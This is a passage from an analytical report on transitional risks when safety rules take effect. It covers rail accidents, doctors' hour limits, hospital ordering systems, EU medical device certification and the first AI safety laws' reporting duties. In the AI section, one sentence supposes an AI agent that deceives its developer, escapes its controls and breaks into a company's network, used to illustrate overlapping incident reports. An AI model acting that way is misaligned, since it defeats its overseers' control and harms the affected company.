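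A test of the first year alone would be more sensitive. The table below applies the same 5% standard to the published figures. It assumes that the earlier trend is exactly right and that the numbers vary only by chance, so the real thresholds would be higher.

| Accidents | Expected in one year | Needed to stand out from chance | Size of rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, significant train accidents (average year) | 127 | 147 | 15% |
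| Norway, rail accidents (1997) | 58 | 72 | 24% |
| Japan, train accidents (1987) | 29 | 39 | 36% |
| Norway, aviation accidents (2000) | 1.8 | 5 | 170% |
| Britain, fatal train collisions and derailments (average year) | 1.1 | 4 | 270% |

Norwegian aviation is the only series here known to have reached its threshold in the first year, and the later figures make it unlikely that the transition was the cause. Norway's railways had 37 accidents in 1997. Japan had 26 train accidents in 1987, the year it privatised its national railway. Both numbers are below the trend, which is reasonable evidence against a large rise.

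Japan also shows how misleading a short baseline can be. Accidents per kilometre were 38% higher in 1987 than in 1986, but 1986 was an unusually good year, and the 1987 rate was still lower than in 1985.

A smaller rise could have gone undetected in all of these tests. In the earlier illustrative model, with its starting values, total risk over the first 12 months is only about 6% above the old level. A 6% rise in the British series of significant train accidents, the most sensitive series in the table, would add seven or eight accidents a year, but chance alone often moves the yearly total by 11.

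## Hospitals: limits on doctors' hours and new record systems

Hospitals record far more deaths than railways or oil platforms, so researchers can detect much smaller rises in risk there. American hospitals have also gone through two changes that took effect on fixed dates. An accreditation body limited trainee doctors' hours, and individual hospitals switched to electronic ordering and record systems. Supporters expected both changes to protect patients, but many doctors feared they would do harm, especially at first.

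### Shorter hours and more handovers

Trainee doctors in the United States, known as residents, used to work extremely long shifts. Reform began after Libby Zion died in a Manhattan hospital in March 1984 while under the care of tired residents. New York State restricted residents' hours in 1989, according to *Finding the elusive balance between reducing fatigue and enhancing education*. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits training programmes, introduced national limits on 1 July 2003.

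According to Penn Medicine's summary, the 2003 rules limited residents to 80 hours a week and 24 hours at a stretch, plus up to six hours for teaching and handing over patients. The rules also required one day off a week and at least ten hours between duty periods.

Critics expected harm because shorter shifts meant fewer residents on call at any one time and more handovers. For example, a doctor going home might forget to mention that a patient was waiting for an urgent test result. Some of this risk should fade as hospitals get better at handovers, but some would remain because shifts stay short.

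Two studies from 2007 tested whether deaths rose after the limits took effect. *Mortality among hospitalized Medicare beneficiaries in the first 2 years* used records of about 8.5 million patients at 3,321 hospitals, all covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. *Mortality among patients in VA hospitals* (Volpp, Rosen and colleagues, 2007) used records of 318,636 patients at 131 hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. Both covered the three years before the limits and the two years after. They counted deaths within 30 days of admission for four medical conditions, including heart attack and stroke, and three kinds of surgery.

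The comparison was between hospitals with different numbers of residents per bed. Hospitals with no residents had no resident hours to cut, so they could serve as a baseline. If the limits did harm, deaths should have risen most, relative to the general trend, in the hospitals with the most residents per bed.

In 2011 ACGME kept the 80-hour week but cut the longest shift from 30 hours to 16 for first-year residents and, for other residents, to 24 hours plus four for handovers and teaching. It also required closer supervision by senior doctors. *Association of the 2011 ACGME Resident Duty Hour Reforms With Mortality and Readmissions* (Patel, Volpp and colleagues, 2014) made the same kind of comparison for the first year under these rules, using nearly 6.4 million Medicare admissions at 3,104 hospitals.

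The table shows the change in the odds of death at a hospital with one resident per bed, relative to a hospital with none, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Limits and patients | Medical conditions | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 2003, Medicare, first year | +3% (−2 to +7) | +5% (−2 to +12) |
| 2003, Medicare, second year | +3% (−1 to +8) | +1% (−5 to +8) |
| 2003, veterans, first year | No significant change | No significant change |
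| 2003, veterans, second year | −26% (−39 to −11) | No significant change |
| 2011, Medicare, first year | 0% (−4 to +3) | −1% (−6 to +4) |

None of the first-year results shows a significant rise. The Medicare study couldn't quite exclude a rise in medical deaths as large as the 6% first-year rise in the earlier illustrative model, or one nearly twice as large in surgical deaths. Kevin Volpp's claim to HealthDay (2007) that the researchers could say "conclusively" that the 2003 limits had not worsened mortality was therefore a little too strong. The 2011 study could exclude rises that large, at least for a hospital with one resident per bed. Most teaching hospitals have far fewer residents per bed, so any effect on their patients would have been smaller.

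A yearly figure can also hide a brief rise in deaths at the start. If deaths had risen by 20% in the first two months and then returned to normal, the total for the year would have been about 3% higher. Medical deaths rose by about that much in the first year after the 2003 limits, an increase the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance.

Deaths at the veterans' hospitals did not change significantly in the first year, but deaths among medical patients fell in the second, which suggests that the benefit was delayed. Less tired doctors may already have been preventing deaths in the first year, while clumsy handovers caused about as many. The transition would then have done some harm without raising patients' overall risk.

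Volpp suggested that the veterans' hospitals did better because residents provided more of the care there and probably had lighter workloads, making the limits easier to obey. The hospitals also had better computer systems, which could have made handovers safer. But some of the improvement looks too large for the limits to explain. The odds of dying after a heart attack fell by 52%, while the much bigger Medicare study found no significant improvement. Something else may have changed at the veterans' hospitals with the most residents.

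### Did hospitals actually change?

The 2011 result is reassuring only if hospitals obeyed the new limits. A year beforehand, 94% of training programmes said they were exceeding the 16-hour limit for first-year residents, so nearly all had to reorganise. Patel and colleagues note that little is known about how many did. If many programmes didn't reorganise, the study is weak evidence about the danger of changing.

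Hospitals that did comply may have given more of the work to senior doctors, who have more experience than the residents they replaced. Closer supervision could have helped too. A small team of specialists, however, may have no one better qualified to take over the work.

The American Medical Association's *Duty-hour limits have no effect on patient outcomes* describes another study, which compared teaching and nonteaching hospitals for two years before and two years after the 2011 limits. It also found no effect on patient outcomes, but the researchers thought the possible harm from handovers and poorly prepared trainees might still justify revising the rules.

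Averages across many conditions could hide harm in one specialty, and stroke is the main concern in these studies. After the 2003 limits, stroke deaths among Medicare patients rose at the more teaching-intensive hospitals relative to the others, but the rise had begun before the limits took effect. After the 2011 limits, stroke patients at those hospitals had 6% higher odds of being readmitted within 30 days. That result did not hold in several of the researchers' checks, and it was one of 14 tests of deaths and readmissions. If the tests were independent and the limits had no effect, there would be about an even chance of at least one significant result.

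*Restricted duty hours for surgeons and impact on residents quality of life* describes many surveys in which surgical residents and programme directors expected the limits on hours to harm care, because patients would be passed between doctors who didn't know them. Like the complaints of the American nuclear utilities, these were predictions, and the national death figures don't support them.

Later research mostly concerns the lasting effect of shorter shifts. A 2025 meta-analysis, *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients*, pooled 25 studies and found 11% lower odds of death with shorter shifts, in both surgical and non-surgical specialties. But the benefit outside surgery disappeared when the analysis excluded 11 studies that covered more than five years. Hospital deaths tend to fall over long periods for many reasons, so some of the improvement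 in the longer studies may not have come from the limits.

The meta-analysis also pooled two randomised trials, in which deaths were 2% higher with shorter shifts. The interval ran from no change to 5% higher, and the researchers did not count the effect as significant. Even a perfect trial of this kind can miss the risk that arises while rules are being introduced. One large American trial, whose plan appears in *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models*, randomly assigned 63 training programmes to either the 2011 rules or more flexible ones for the academic year 2015–16. The 2011 rules were four years old by then, so it was the programmes with the flexible rules that had to learn new routines.

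The limits on hours are in some ways a severe test of the idea that losing staff time is dangerous, because they directly reduced residents' time with patients. A reporting rule takes time away only if the same people have to write the reports. But the limits also made doctors less tired from the first week, and a reporting rule has no immediate benefit like this to offset the lost hours. The good results therefore don't show that rules that mainly require documents would turn out as well.

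### More deaths after a new ordering system

A change of computer system shows what can happen when staff have to relearn routines they use for every patient, although it is not a safety law. The most alarming result comes from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which introduced a commercial electronic system for ordering drugs and tests in October 2002. The whole hospital switched over in six days.

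In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) set out to test whether a new computerized system for entering doctors' orders reduced deaths among 1,942 children whom other hospitals had transferred to Pittsburgh for specialist care. In the 13 months before the switch, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.8%), compared with 36 of 548 (6.6%) in the five months after it. At the old rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died, roughly 21 fewer than did. After adjustment for other differences between the patients, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high as before, with a 95% interval from 1.94 to 5.55.

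The likely causes resemble the diversion described earlier. Han and colleagues found that entering an order took longer than writing it by hand. Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, add that placing orders took time doctors would otherwise have spent with patients. The hospital had also moved drugs from the bedside to the pharmacy, so they took longer to reach a child. A delay of a few minutes can be fatal to a very sick child who has just arrived by ambulance, though it matters little to most patients.

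The system may have made medicines safer, which is what the hospital bought it to do. The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006) mentions another study at the same hospital that found a significant improvement in adverse drug events (harm from medicines). If both results are right, a hospital that tracked only drug safety would have thought the change had gone well. Han and colleagues recommended that hospitals monitor deaths as well as medication errors.

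But the study has serious weaknesses. It had no comparison hospital. The five months after the switch ran from autumn to about March, while the earlier period included a full year, so seasonal illness could explain part of the rise if the adjustment missed it. The data also end too early to show whether the extra deaths stopped once staff were used to the system. Practice might reduce the delays caused by a slow ordering screen, but not those caused by a badly placed drug cupboard.

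### Hospitals that prepared differently

Another children's hospital introduced the same system, and deaths in its children's intensive care unit didn't change in the following 13 months, according to *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006). Its managers had first met their counterparts from Pittsburgh to work out what had gone wrong there. The hospital prepared standard sets of orders so that doctors had less to type, let staff obtain drugs outside the system in an emergency, and stressed that doctors and nurses should keep talking face to face.

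Longhurst, Parast and Sandborg found that the adjusted death rate at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford fell by 20% after the hospital introduced an ordering system in November 2007, equivalent to about 36 fewer deaths in 18 months. The interval around that estimate ran from 0.8% to 40%, so the true benefit could have been tiny. Stanford Medicine (2010) also acknowledged that other efforts to improve care may have contributed. Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* says that the hospital did not have even a temporary rise in deaths, and credits preparation based on the experience of other children's hospitals with the same core system.

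Speed alone doesn't explain the difference between Pittsburgh and Stanford. Pittsburgh switched in six days, but Stanford's switch was also quick, and Today's Hospitalist calls it a "big-bang" implementation. Preparation probably mattered more. Part of the contrast may also come from which patients the researchers counted. Stanford's figure covers nearly the whole hospital, so a rise among a few hundred newly transferred children could easily go unnoticed in that average.

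The later hospitals could also learn from Pittsburgh's mistakes. When a rule applies to every organisation on the same day, none of them can learn from earlier adopters' mistakes.

Healthcare Innovation also describes a hospital whose staff traced the causes of a rise in deaths and reversed the increase. This kind of extra risk ends because someone notices and fixes the problem, whereas other risks fade with practice. In a hospital that wasn't counting deaths, the extra risk might have continued indefinitely.

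Pittsburgh's result is unusual. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients in hospital and primary healthcare settings*, a 2024 review, counted 54 results on electronic records and deaths. Two showed a significant rise in deaths, 23 a significant fall and 29 neither. Even if the systems had no effect, chance would produce one or two significant rises among 54 results. But the count does not separate a hospital's first months with a new system from later years, so it is better evidence on whether the systems are worth having than on the danger of introducing them.

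### Seventeen hospitals and their neighbours

Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) studied 17 American hospitals that switched on a new record system on a verifiable date in 2011 or 2012. They compared Medicare patients admitted in the 90 days before and after the switch, and used 399 other hospitals in the same regions as a comparison group. This is close to the ideal test of transitional risk described at the start.

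In the 17 hospitals, the share of patients who died within 30 days of admission rose from 6.74% to 7.15%. Harmful events such as complications rose from 10.5 to 11.4 per 1,000 admissions, while readmissions fell from 19.9% to 19.0%. None of these changes differed significantly from those at neighbouring hospitals. Harvard Medical School also reports no change among sicker patients, or at hospitals moving from paper to electronic records, where staff had the most to learn.

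The study clearly rules out anything like the Pittsburgh result as a normal consequence of switching, but it is less informative about small effects. The unadjusted relative rise in deaths was 6%. With about 27,000 admissions in each period, before and after the switch, a rise smaller than roughly 7% would usually be indistinguishable from chance. Barnett and colleagues correctly reported finding no overall harm, but their figures are also consistent with a modest temporary rise in deaths.

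They also left out hospitals that had switched in stages, according to NEJM Journal Watch. A clear date makes the comparison cleaner, but the study can't show whether a gradual change is safer or more dangerous than a sudden one. There isn't much other evidence on this question. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a 2023 review, found 40 publications on hospitals replacing one electronic system with another, and most of them described a single site with strong research resources. Such sites are probably better than average at managing the change.

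Medicare admissions at the 17 hospitals fell by 6.3% after the switch, compared with 2.9% at the neighbouring hospitals. The 17 may have deliberately booked fewer patients while staff were slow with the new system, which could help explain how they coped, or the difference may be unrelated to the switch. If they did reduce their workload, the result shows that a hospital can change systems safely when it makes room for the work, but it is weaker evidence that a hospital running at full capacity could do the same.

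## Medical devices in the European Union

A company that sells pacemakers or hip implants in the European Union can't comply with the newest safety rules until an outside assessor certifies its products. It therefore has less control over timing than American hospitals, which could switch on a new record system when they felt ready. There were too few assessors, and a transition that was due to end in May 2024 will now run until the end of 2028.

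### New certificates for old devices

The EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) in April 2017, along with a related regulation for diagnostic tests such as those for HIV and pregnancy. These replaced older directives under which safety crises had arisen, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025). Mondaq's *The EU Medical Device Shake‑Up* lists stricter requirements for clinical evidence and for monitoring devices after sale among the main changes.

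Notified bodies, most of them private companies, do the checking. National authorities license them, and each manufacturer hires a notified body and pays its fees. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system, which covers how the company designs, makes and monitors its products. For riskier devices, it also examines the evidence on the product itself and issues a second certificate. The MDR raised the standards for notified bodies too, so they needed new licences to certify anything under it.

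The MDR did not permanently exempt existing devices. Even an implant that surgeons had used for twenty years needed a new certificate, because otherwise the stricter tests would have covered only new products. According to Reed Tech, a compliance software company, a manufacturer could keep selling a device under its old certificate for a limited time, but only if it did not significantly change the design.

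### How the deadlines moved

The MDR was due to apply from 26 May 2020, and the last certificates issued under the old rules would expire four years later. The pandemic delayed the start to 26 May 2021, but the expiry date stayed at 26 May 2024, so companies and assessors had three years of overlap instead of four.

In January 2023 the European Commission proposed more time in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, and the EU agreed to it that March. Higher-risk devices such as implants now have until December 2027. Medium- and lower-risk devices have until December 2028; EUbusiness gives syringes and reusable surgical instruments as examples. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply for a new certificate by 26 May 2024, according to DLA Piper's *Extended transition period gives medical device industry extra time to comply*.

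The table shows running totals from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a Commission-funded series of surveys of notified bodies.

| Date | Stage | Applications | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | MDR starts to apply | 2,721 | 340 |
| October 2022 | Last count before the proposed extension | 8,120 | 1,990 |
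| March 2023 | EU agrees the extension | 10,818 | 2,951 |
| June 2024 | A month after the deadline to apply | 25,987 | 8,900 |
| February 2025 | | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | Latest survey | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The gap of almost 15,000 in the last row does not measure the backlog, because about 9,700 of the applications were for changes to existing certificates, manufacturers withdrew others, and one application can lead to several certificates. Only about 9,700 of the certificates in the total were first-time certificates.

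Companies filed 5,563 applications between the February and June 2024 surveys, more than in any other survey interval and over twice as many as in the previous four months. Many had evidently waited for the deadline, so assessors received a large amount of work at once.

### Assessors or manufacturers?

The original deadline could no longer be met when the Commission acted. The Commission counted 21,376 old certificates due to expire between January 2023 and 26 May 2024, 80% of them in the last five months. Notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 new certificates by the May 2024 deadline. Replacing the old certificates one for one would have required more than 1,000 new ones a month from October 2022, but the forecast implied about 260 a month. The forecast turned out to be slightly pessimistic, but notified bodies had still issued only 8,900 new certificates by the end of June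 2024.

Part of the reason is that licensing a new notified body takes a long time, 842 days on average according to the European Commission. A body that applied on the day the EU adopted the MDR, and took the average time, would have received its licence in late July 2019. Most notified bodies now take at least another 13 months to issue a certificate. At those speeds, the new body's first customers would have missed the original start date of May 2020 even if they had prepared perfectly. Their old certificates would have covered existing products for a while, but not new ones.

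The number of notified bodies has grown from 36 in January 2023 to about 50 in mid-2024 and 52 in February 2026. The number of certificates they issue has grown much faster, from roughly 150 a month in mid-2022 to nearly 490 a month in the year to February 2026. Notified bodies must have become larger or quicker, unless most of the increase comes from reissued certificates, which probably need less work.

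It isn't clear that capacity is still growing. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) covers members of the notified bodies' association, which issue about four-fifths of all certificates. Its totals imply they issued 4,810 MDR certificates in 2024 and 4,270 in 2025, a fall of 11%. The official survey shows a rise of about 12% in the year to February 2026 compared with the year before, but some notified bodies changed how they count.

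Certificates have not become noticeably quicker to obtain either. In February 2026, 62% of notified bodies said they took 13 to 18 months from signing a contract to certifying a quality management system. When a product certificate was also needed, 51% took 13 to 18 months, 31% took 19 to 24 months and 10% took longer. These percentages count every notified body equally, regardless of size. A Commission survey released in August 2025 gave similar times.

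Manufacturers caused much of this delay. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that, in that 2025 survey, manufacturers had the file for 58% of the time and notified bodies had it for 42%. Even if notified bodies had worked instantly, an 18-month certification would still have taken more than ten months. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies said in 2026 that more than half of the submissions they received were complete, a share no better than in 2022. Notified bodies have a reason to blame manufacturers, but incomplete files also waste their time, which makes other manufacturers wait longer.

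The shortage of assessors has probably eased since 2022. In about two-thirds of cases, a manufacturer now gets a signed contract within two months of applying. Notified bodies cited a lack of resources as a reason for refusing an application only 30 times, compared with 131 times for an incomplete application.

The number of assessors therefore limited how soon the whole industry could finish. A company that prepared well could move up the queue and save itself months, but this did not increase the number of assessors. The same limit applies to any rule that depends on outside checks, including one that relied on AI auditors. Britain's offshore regulator had a similar backlog of safety cases and met its deadline by accepting promises of later repairs. The EU instead postponed its deadline, as it later did with the AI Act's high-risk duties.

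### Devices withdrawn or in short supply

Industry and officials have both warned that the MDR could harm patients by removing safe devices from the market. In 2023 the Commission said that expiring certificates might cause shortages and put patient safety at risk. It made this forecast without a dedicated impact assessment because its proposal to extend the certificates was urgent. The extension prevented most of the expiries, so nobody can observe how bad the shortages of 2024 would have been without it.

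A study by the consultancy EY for the Commission found that more than half of medical device companies in the EU had reduced their product ranges to cope with the rules, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. Although the Commission paid for the study, the figure presumably rests on what companies reported about themselves.

A smaller range of devices can harm patients if the discontinued products have no substitute. Hospitals can replace one of twenty similar bandages, but surgeons may have to improvise if a company drops the only heart catheter small enough for a newborn baby. For some of the discontinued products, the makers may have been unable to produce the clinical evidence that the MDR requires, in which case the rule worked as intended.

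The European Commission concluded in its 2025 evaluation that the rules had reduced the availability of devices, though it warned that its data were limited. The European Parliament had said in an October 2024 resolution that problems with the rules had led to shortages. Neither finding measures harm to patients, and the evaluation's summary gives no figures for delayed operations, injuries or deaths.

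In its *Consumer Recommendations Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks every member state to set up a public database of device shortages. With these records, a researcher could compare patients at hospitals that depended on a withdrawn device with patients at hospitals that used a different one. The 3,509 old certificates that expired between May 2021 and December 2022, before the extension, would be a good place to start.

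Only some of this harm would be transitional. If a device is unavailable for eight months while its maker waits for a certificate, the problem ends when the certificate arrives, but if the maker drops the device because certification costs more than the product earns, it will probably never come back.

### Engineers and unchanged designs

The second complaint is that the rules divert engineers from improving products to assembling evidence about existing versions. This is plausible because the assessment process often lasts over a year, and for more than half of that time the file is with the manufacturer, whose staff have to answer the assessor's questions. The European Commission found compliance costs disproportionate, especially for small companies, which are the least likely to have separate staff for regulatory work.

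But figures for costs and months don't measure engineering hours. The official surveys of notified bodies count applications and certificates, so they can't show who prepared the files or what those people would otherwise have done. Companies could be surveyed about the hours, although those that want lighter rules would have a reason to overstate them. Even an accurate count would establish only the weak form of the claim.

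The transition rules give companies a clearer reason to leave a design alone. Suppose a company wants to redesign an infusion pump so that nurses are less likely to miss its alarm. If the redesign counts as a significant change, the old certificate no longer covers the pump, and the company needs a new one before it can sell the redesigned pump. The company may decide to wait, even if it has engineers to spare. ACRP's *EU Adopts New Approach to Medical Device Regulation Deadlines* (2023) pointed out that the 2023 extension did not solve this problem. The extension also lengthened the period in which companies have this reason to wait.

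Even after a device has its new MDR certificate, changes to it can need an assessor's approval. Applications for such changes make up about 30% of the total in the official survey. Some are probably administrative, but any that would make a device safer have to wait in the same queue as all other applications.

### The safety cost of waiting

Extending the deadline avoided one danger, but it prolonged another. Higher-risk devices that passed only the old tests can stay on sale until December 2027, more than ten years after the EU decided those tests were inadequate. The extension covers only devices that are considered safe, and notified bodies must monitor them. But a device can look safe because nobody has studied it closely, and the stricter clinical evidence is required partly to find hidden problems.

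It is unknown how many of the 21,376 old certificates covered products that the new assessment would have removed or forced their makers to change. If only 1% did, the extension kept the products under about 210 certificates on sale for up to three and a half or four and a half more years. Notified bodies have refused 989 applications, about 3%, but most often because the device fell outside the assessor's licence or the paperwork was incomplete. Companies with weak products may also never have applied, so the refusal rate is a poor guide to how many old devices are unsafe.

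The EU limited this drawback by giving the riskiest devices the shortest extension. Whether the extension saved lives overall depends on how many patients would have gone without a useful device in 2024 and how many have since been harmed by an inadequately tested one. The official figures on certificates don't show either number.

### Another change of rules

The Commission proposed simplifying the MDR on 16 December 2025, before the transition had finished. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) says notified bodies would have to complete assessments by set deadlines. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, some devices would move to a lower risk class, routine audits would take place every two years, and manufacturers could use a wider range of evidence. Companies would also have 30 days instead of 15 to report certain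 serious incidents.

EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025) gives the Commission's estimate that the changes would save €3.3 billion a year, about 2% of the value of the European device market. A yearly saving implies that the Commission sees much of the rules' burden as permanent.

The proposal would also replace certificates that expire after five years with periodic reviews. This could greatly affect whether the remaining deadlines are met. Notified bodies had issued about 5,600 MDR certificates by October 2023, and under the present rules many of these will come up for renewal by October 2028. Assessors would have to renew them while still working through devices that have never had an MDR certificate.

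Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants to allow some updates to a device without a complete new assessment, which would weaken the incentive to leave designs unchanged. The full Parliament expected to vote at its 14–17 December session and could then begin negotiations with the member states. On the day of the committee vote, the TÜV-Verband, a German association whose members sell inspections and certification, warned that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members would lose business if there were fewer checks, but the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) exists because the EU judged earlier checks on devices too weak.

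## The first AI safety laws in the European Union and the United States

The first AI safety laws mostly require developers to test their own models, explain how they manage severe risks and report serious incidents. In the EU, a developer can sell general-purpose AI models without an outside assessor's certificate, which a maker of hip implants needs. The length of the transition therefore depends mainly on how much of the required work a company already did and on who has to do the rest.

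### Duties and dates

The EU and three American states have set the dates that matter most to frontier developers.

| Date | Law | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53, California | Compulsory safety frameworks and incident reports |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act | Investigations and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
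| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act, New York | Faster incident reports and more detailed frameworks |
| 2 August 2027 | AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | AI Act | High-risk duties, after the postponement of July 2026 |
| 2028 | SB 315, Illinois | Audits |

The extra time for older models gave companies an incentive to release a model just before August 2025. The incentive was probably weak, because developers tend to replace their best models quickly, and each replacement has to comply straight away.

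The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms the postponement of the high-risk duties. The delay probably saves frontier safety teams little work, because most of those duties will fall on other companies or other teams.

Most of the recurring work for frontier safety staff comes from the Code of Practice and SB 53. According to Kodama and Chen, the Code gives a company two days to file a first report on an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must explain the root cause and the chain of events. An incident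 that took 12 weeks to resolve would need at least four reports.

The Code also tells companies to have independent outside evaluators test each new model, unless it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. It recommends giving the evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. The company's engineers have to set up this access and answer the evaluators' questions, probably in the busy weeks before release.

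SB 53 generally gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. When an employee anonymously reports a serious danger, the company must provide monthly updates on its investigation.

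From January 2027, one incident could require three reports. If an AI agent deceived its developer, escaped its controls and broke into a European company's network, the developer might have to report to New York within 72 hours, to the EU within five days and to California within 15 days. Most of the facts would be the same, so the later reports should take less time than the first. But the first would be due while the incident team was still trying to contain the agent.

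Illinois's audits could create a bottleneck like the one for medical devices if few organisations are qualified to carry them out. Developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare.

The newest EU duty, a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the general-purpose model rules. The Commission was still accepting comments on its draft guidelines, so companies had to comply before they had final guidance. American nuclear utilities complained of a similar problem, requirements that kept changing.

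### A complaint from Microsoft

The claim that the EU's rules would divert safety staff dates from the second draft of the Code of Practice, published in December 2024. Independent experts wrote the Code for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The second draft was twice as long as the first and much more detailed, according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, and it introduced numerical performance indicators.

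The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was written in a hurry, and it says that some passages may be unchanged only because the drafters had not yet got to them. The European Commission described the indicators as preliminary. Much of the argument that winter was therefore about text that the drafters expected to change.

One response, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, is in the German parliament's lobby register. The two-page paper doesn't name an author, but according to the register's entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), Microsoft's German subsidiary filed the paper and sent it to the economy ministry on 10 February 2025.

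Microsoft objected to a requirement that companies report every six months on whether their safety frameworks were adequate and being followed. The paper said this would "divert AI safety engineering and research resources towards producing redundant documentation". Microsoft wanted companies to update their reports only after a major change in a model's risks.

The company that made this prediction would have had to write the reports, and it didn't estimate how many hours they would take. A simple example suggests that the timing of the work could matter more than the total hours. If each report took five of a company's forty testers two weeks, two reports a year would use only about 1% of the team's time. But an eighth of the team would be busy during each two-week period, and one of those periods might fall just before a major release.

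Under Microsoft's alternative, a company that had to report only after noticing a major change in risk might not look for one, whereas a fixed date would at least force it to check. In any case, only the extra effort of writing the first few reports would be transitional.

Other critics made broader claims. CCIA Europe (2024), a technology industry association, said the second draft would introduce measures that "directly threaten the safety and security of AI models". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, another paper in the German register, warned of "possibly dangerous rules". Either phrase could refer to something other than demands on staff time, since a reporting duty can also create danger by putting secrets in more places.

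### Three more employees

Miles Brundage was much less worried about the workload. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, he wrote that a company already taking reasonable steps to assess and limit major risks should need at most one more programme manager, one more lawyer and one more engineer to comply with the rules on severe risks. He said the number might be higher, but not several dozen.

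The estimate is an informed guess, and Brundage doesn't break it down by task. It also predates the American laws, which require more reports. But if it is roughly right, diversion at a well-prepared company would be small.

The effect is small in the earlier illustrative model. If the extra engineer came from the forty testers and nobody filled the gap, the company would lose 2.5% of its testing time at the start. With the other starting values unchanged, risk would rise by 2.5% and return to its old level in less than six weeks. If all three people came from the testing team, risk would rise by 7.5% and take about three months to return to its old level. Both results assume that the extra work decreases over time, whereas Brundage was probably describing jobs that would last as long as the duties.

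Brundage made one exception, for a target that the second draft proposed for the highest levels of risk. Engineering hours spent on elicitation, which means drawing out the full extent of what a model can do, were supposed to average 75% of the hours spent on the company's largest project outside safety. If 200 engineers were training the next model, the company would need the equivalent of 150 on elicitation. Brundage thought companies would have to nearly double their engineering staff or make drastic cuts to other projects. He suspected that the drafters had underestimated the size of a frontier developer's largest project.

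On paper, this target would have moved people towards safety work, but useful testing could have fallen at first because experienced testers might have spent months training a hundred newcomers. A company could also have met the target by relabelling work, since, as Brundage pointed out, safety projects can't be clearly separated from other projects. Microsoft objected that a target based on hours would lock in current testing methods instead of encouraging automation. For example, a company that built a tool to do a month's testing in a day would have logged fewer hours and moved further from the target.

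Brundage also criticised an indicator that required a company's assessments of its own framework to "yield a positive result". Many honest assessments would be mixed, so he feared that companies would bias the process, perhaps without meaning to. This is a version of the measurement problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

Although Brundage expected few extra staff to be needed, he warned that if the rules were inefficient or aimed at the wrong risks, they could give safety "a bad name within companies" and distract employees and governments from more pressing problems. He wasn't predicting that this would happen, and he expected the Code to improve.

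Even if compliance took very few hours, engineers who associate the safety team with pointless forms may stop telling it about problems they notice, and each new form could make this worse. A survey of staff hours would not measure this effect.

Brundage also worried about companies' forecasts of what their future models would be able to do. If the AI Office couldn't store these securely, hackers could use them to decide which company to attack and what to steal. He wanted the EU to ask for less of this information until it had shown that it could keep the forecasts secure. The danger would be transitional if the AI Office's security improved, but it doesn't involve diversion.

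Brundage and Microsoft agreed that duplicate documents wasted effort, but disagreed about how much this mattered, which was their main disagreement. Companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Brundage thought these covered a large fraction of the topics in the Code, and that it would be a waste to rewrite the same information in a slightly different form.

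### What the final Code kept

The European Commission described the third draft as more streamlined, but the draft still had 16 commitments on safety and security for the most advanced models. Microsoft's German subsidiary responded in April 2025 with *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which argued that some provisions would still draw on "finite risk management resources" without clear benefits.

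Its most convincing example was a requirement to describe a model's expected abilities and risks, and the plans for handling them, four weeks after first notifying the AI Office about the model. Training would usually not have finished by then, so safety staff would have had to write a document that their own test results might soon make obsolete.

Microsoft's case against reporting near misses was weaker, because near misses, like the accident precursors that the NRC counted, are one of the few early signs of danger. Microsoft wanted companies to concentrate on confirmed serious incidents, which would mean fewer reports but would also leave out those signs.

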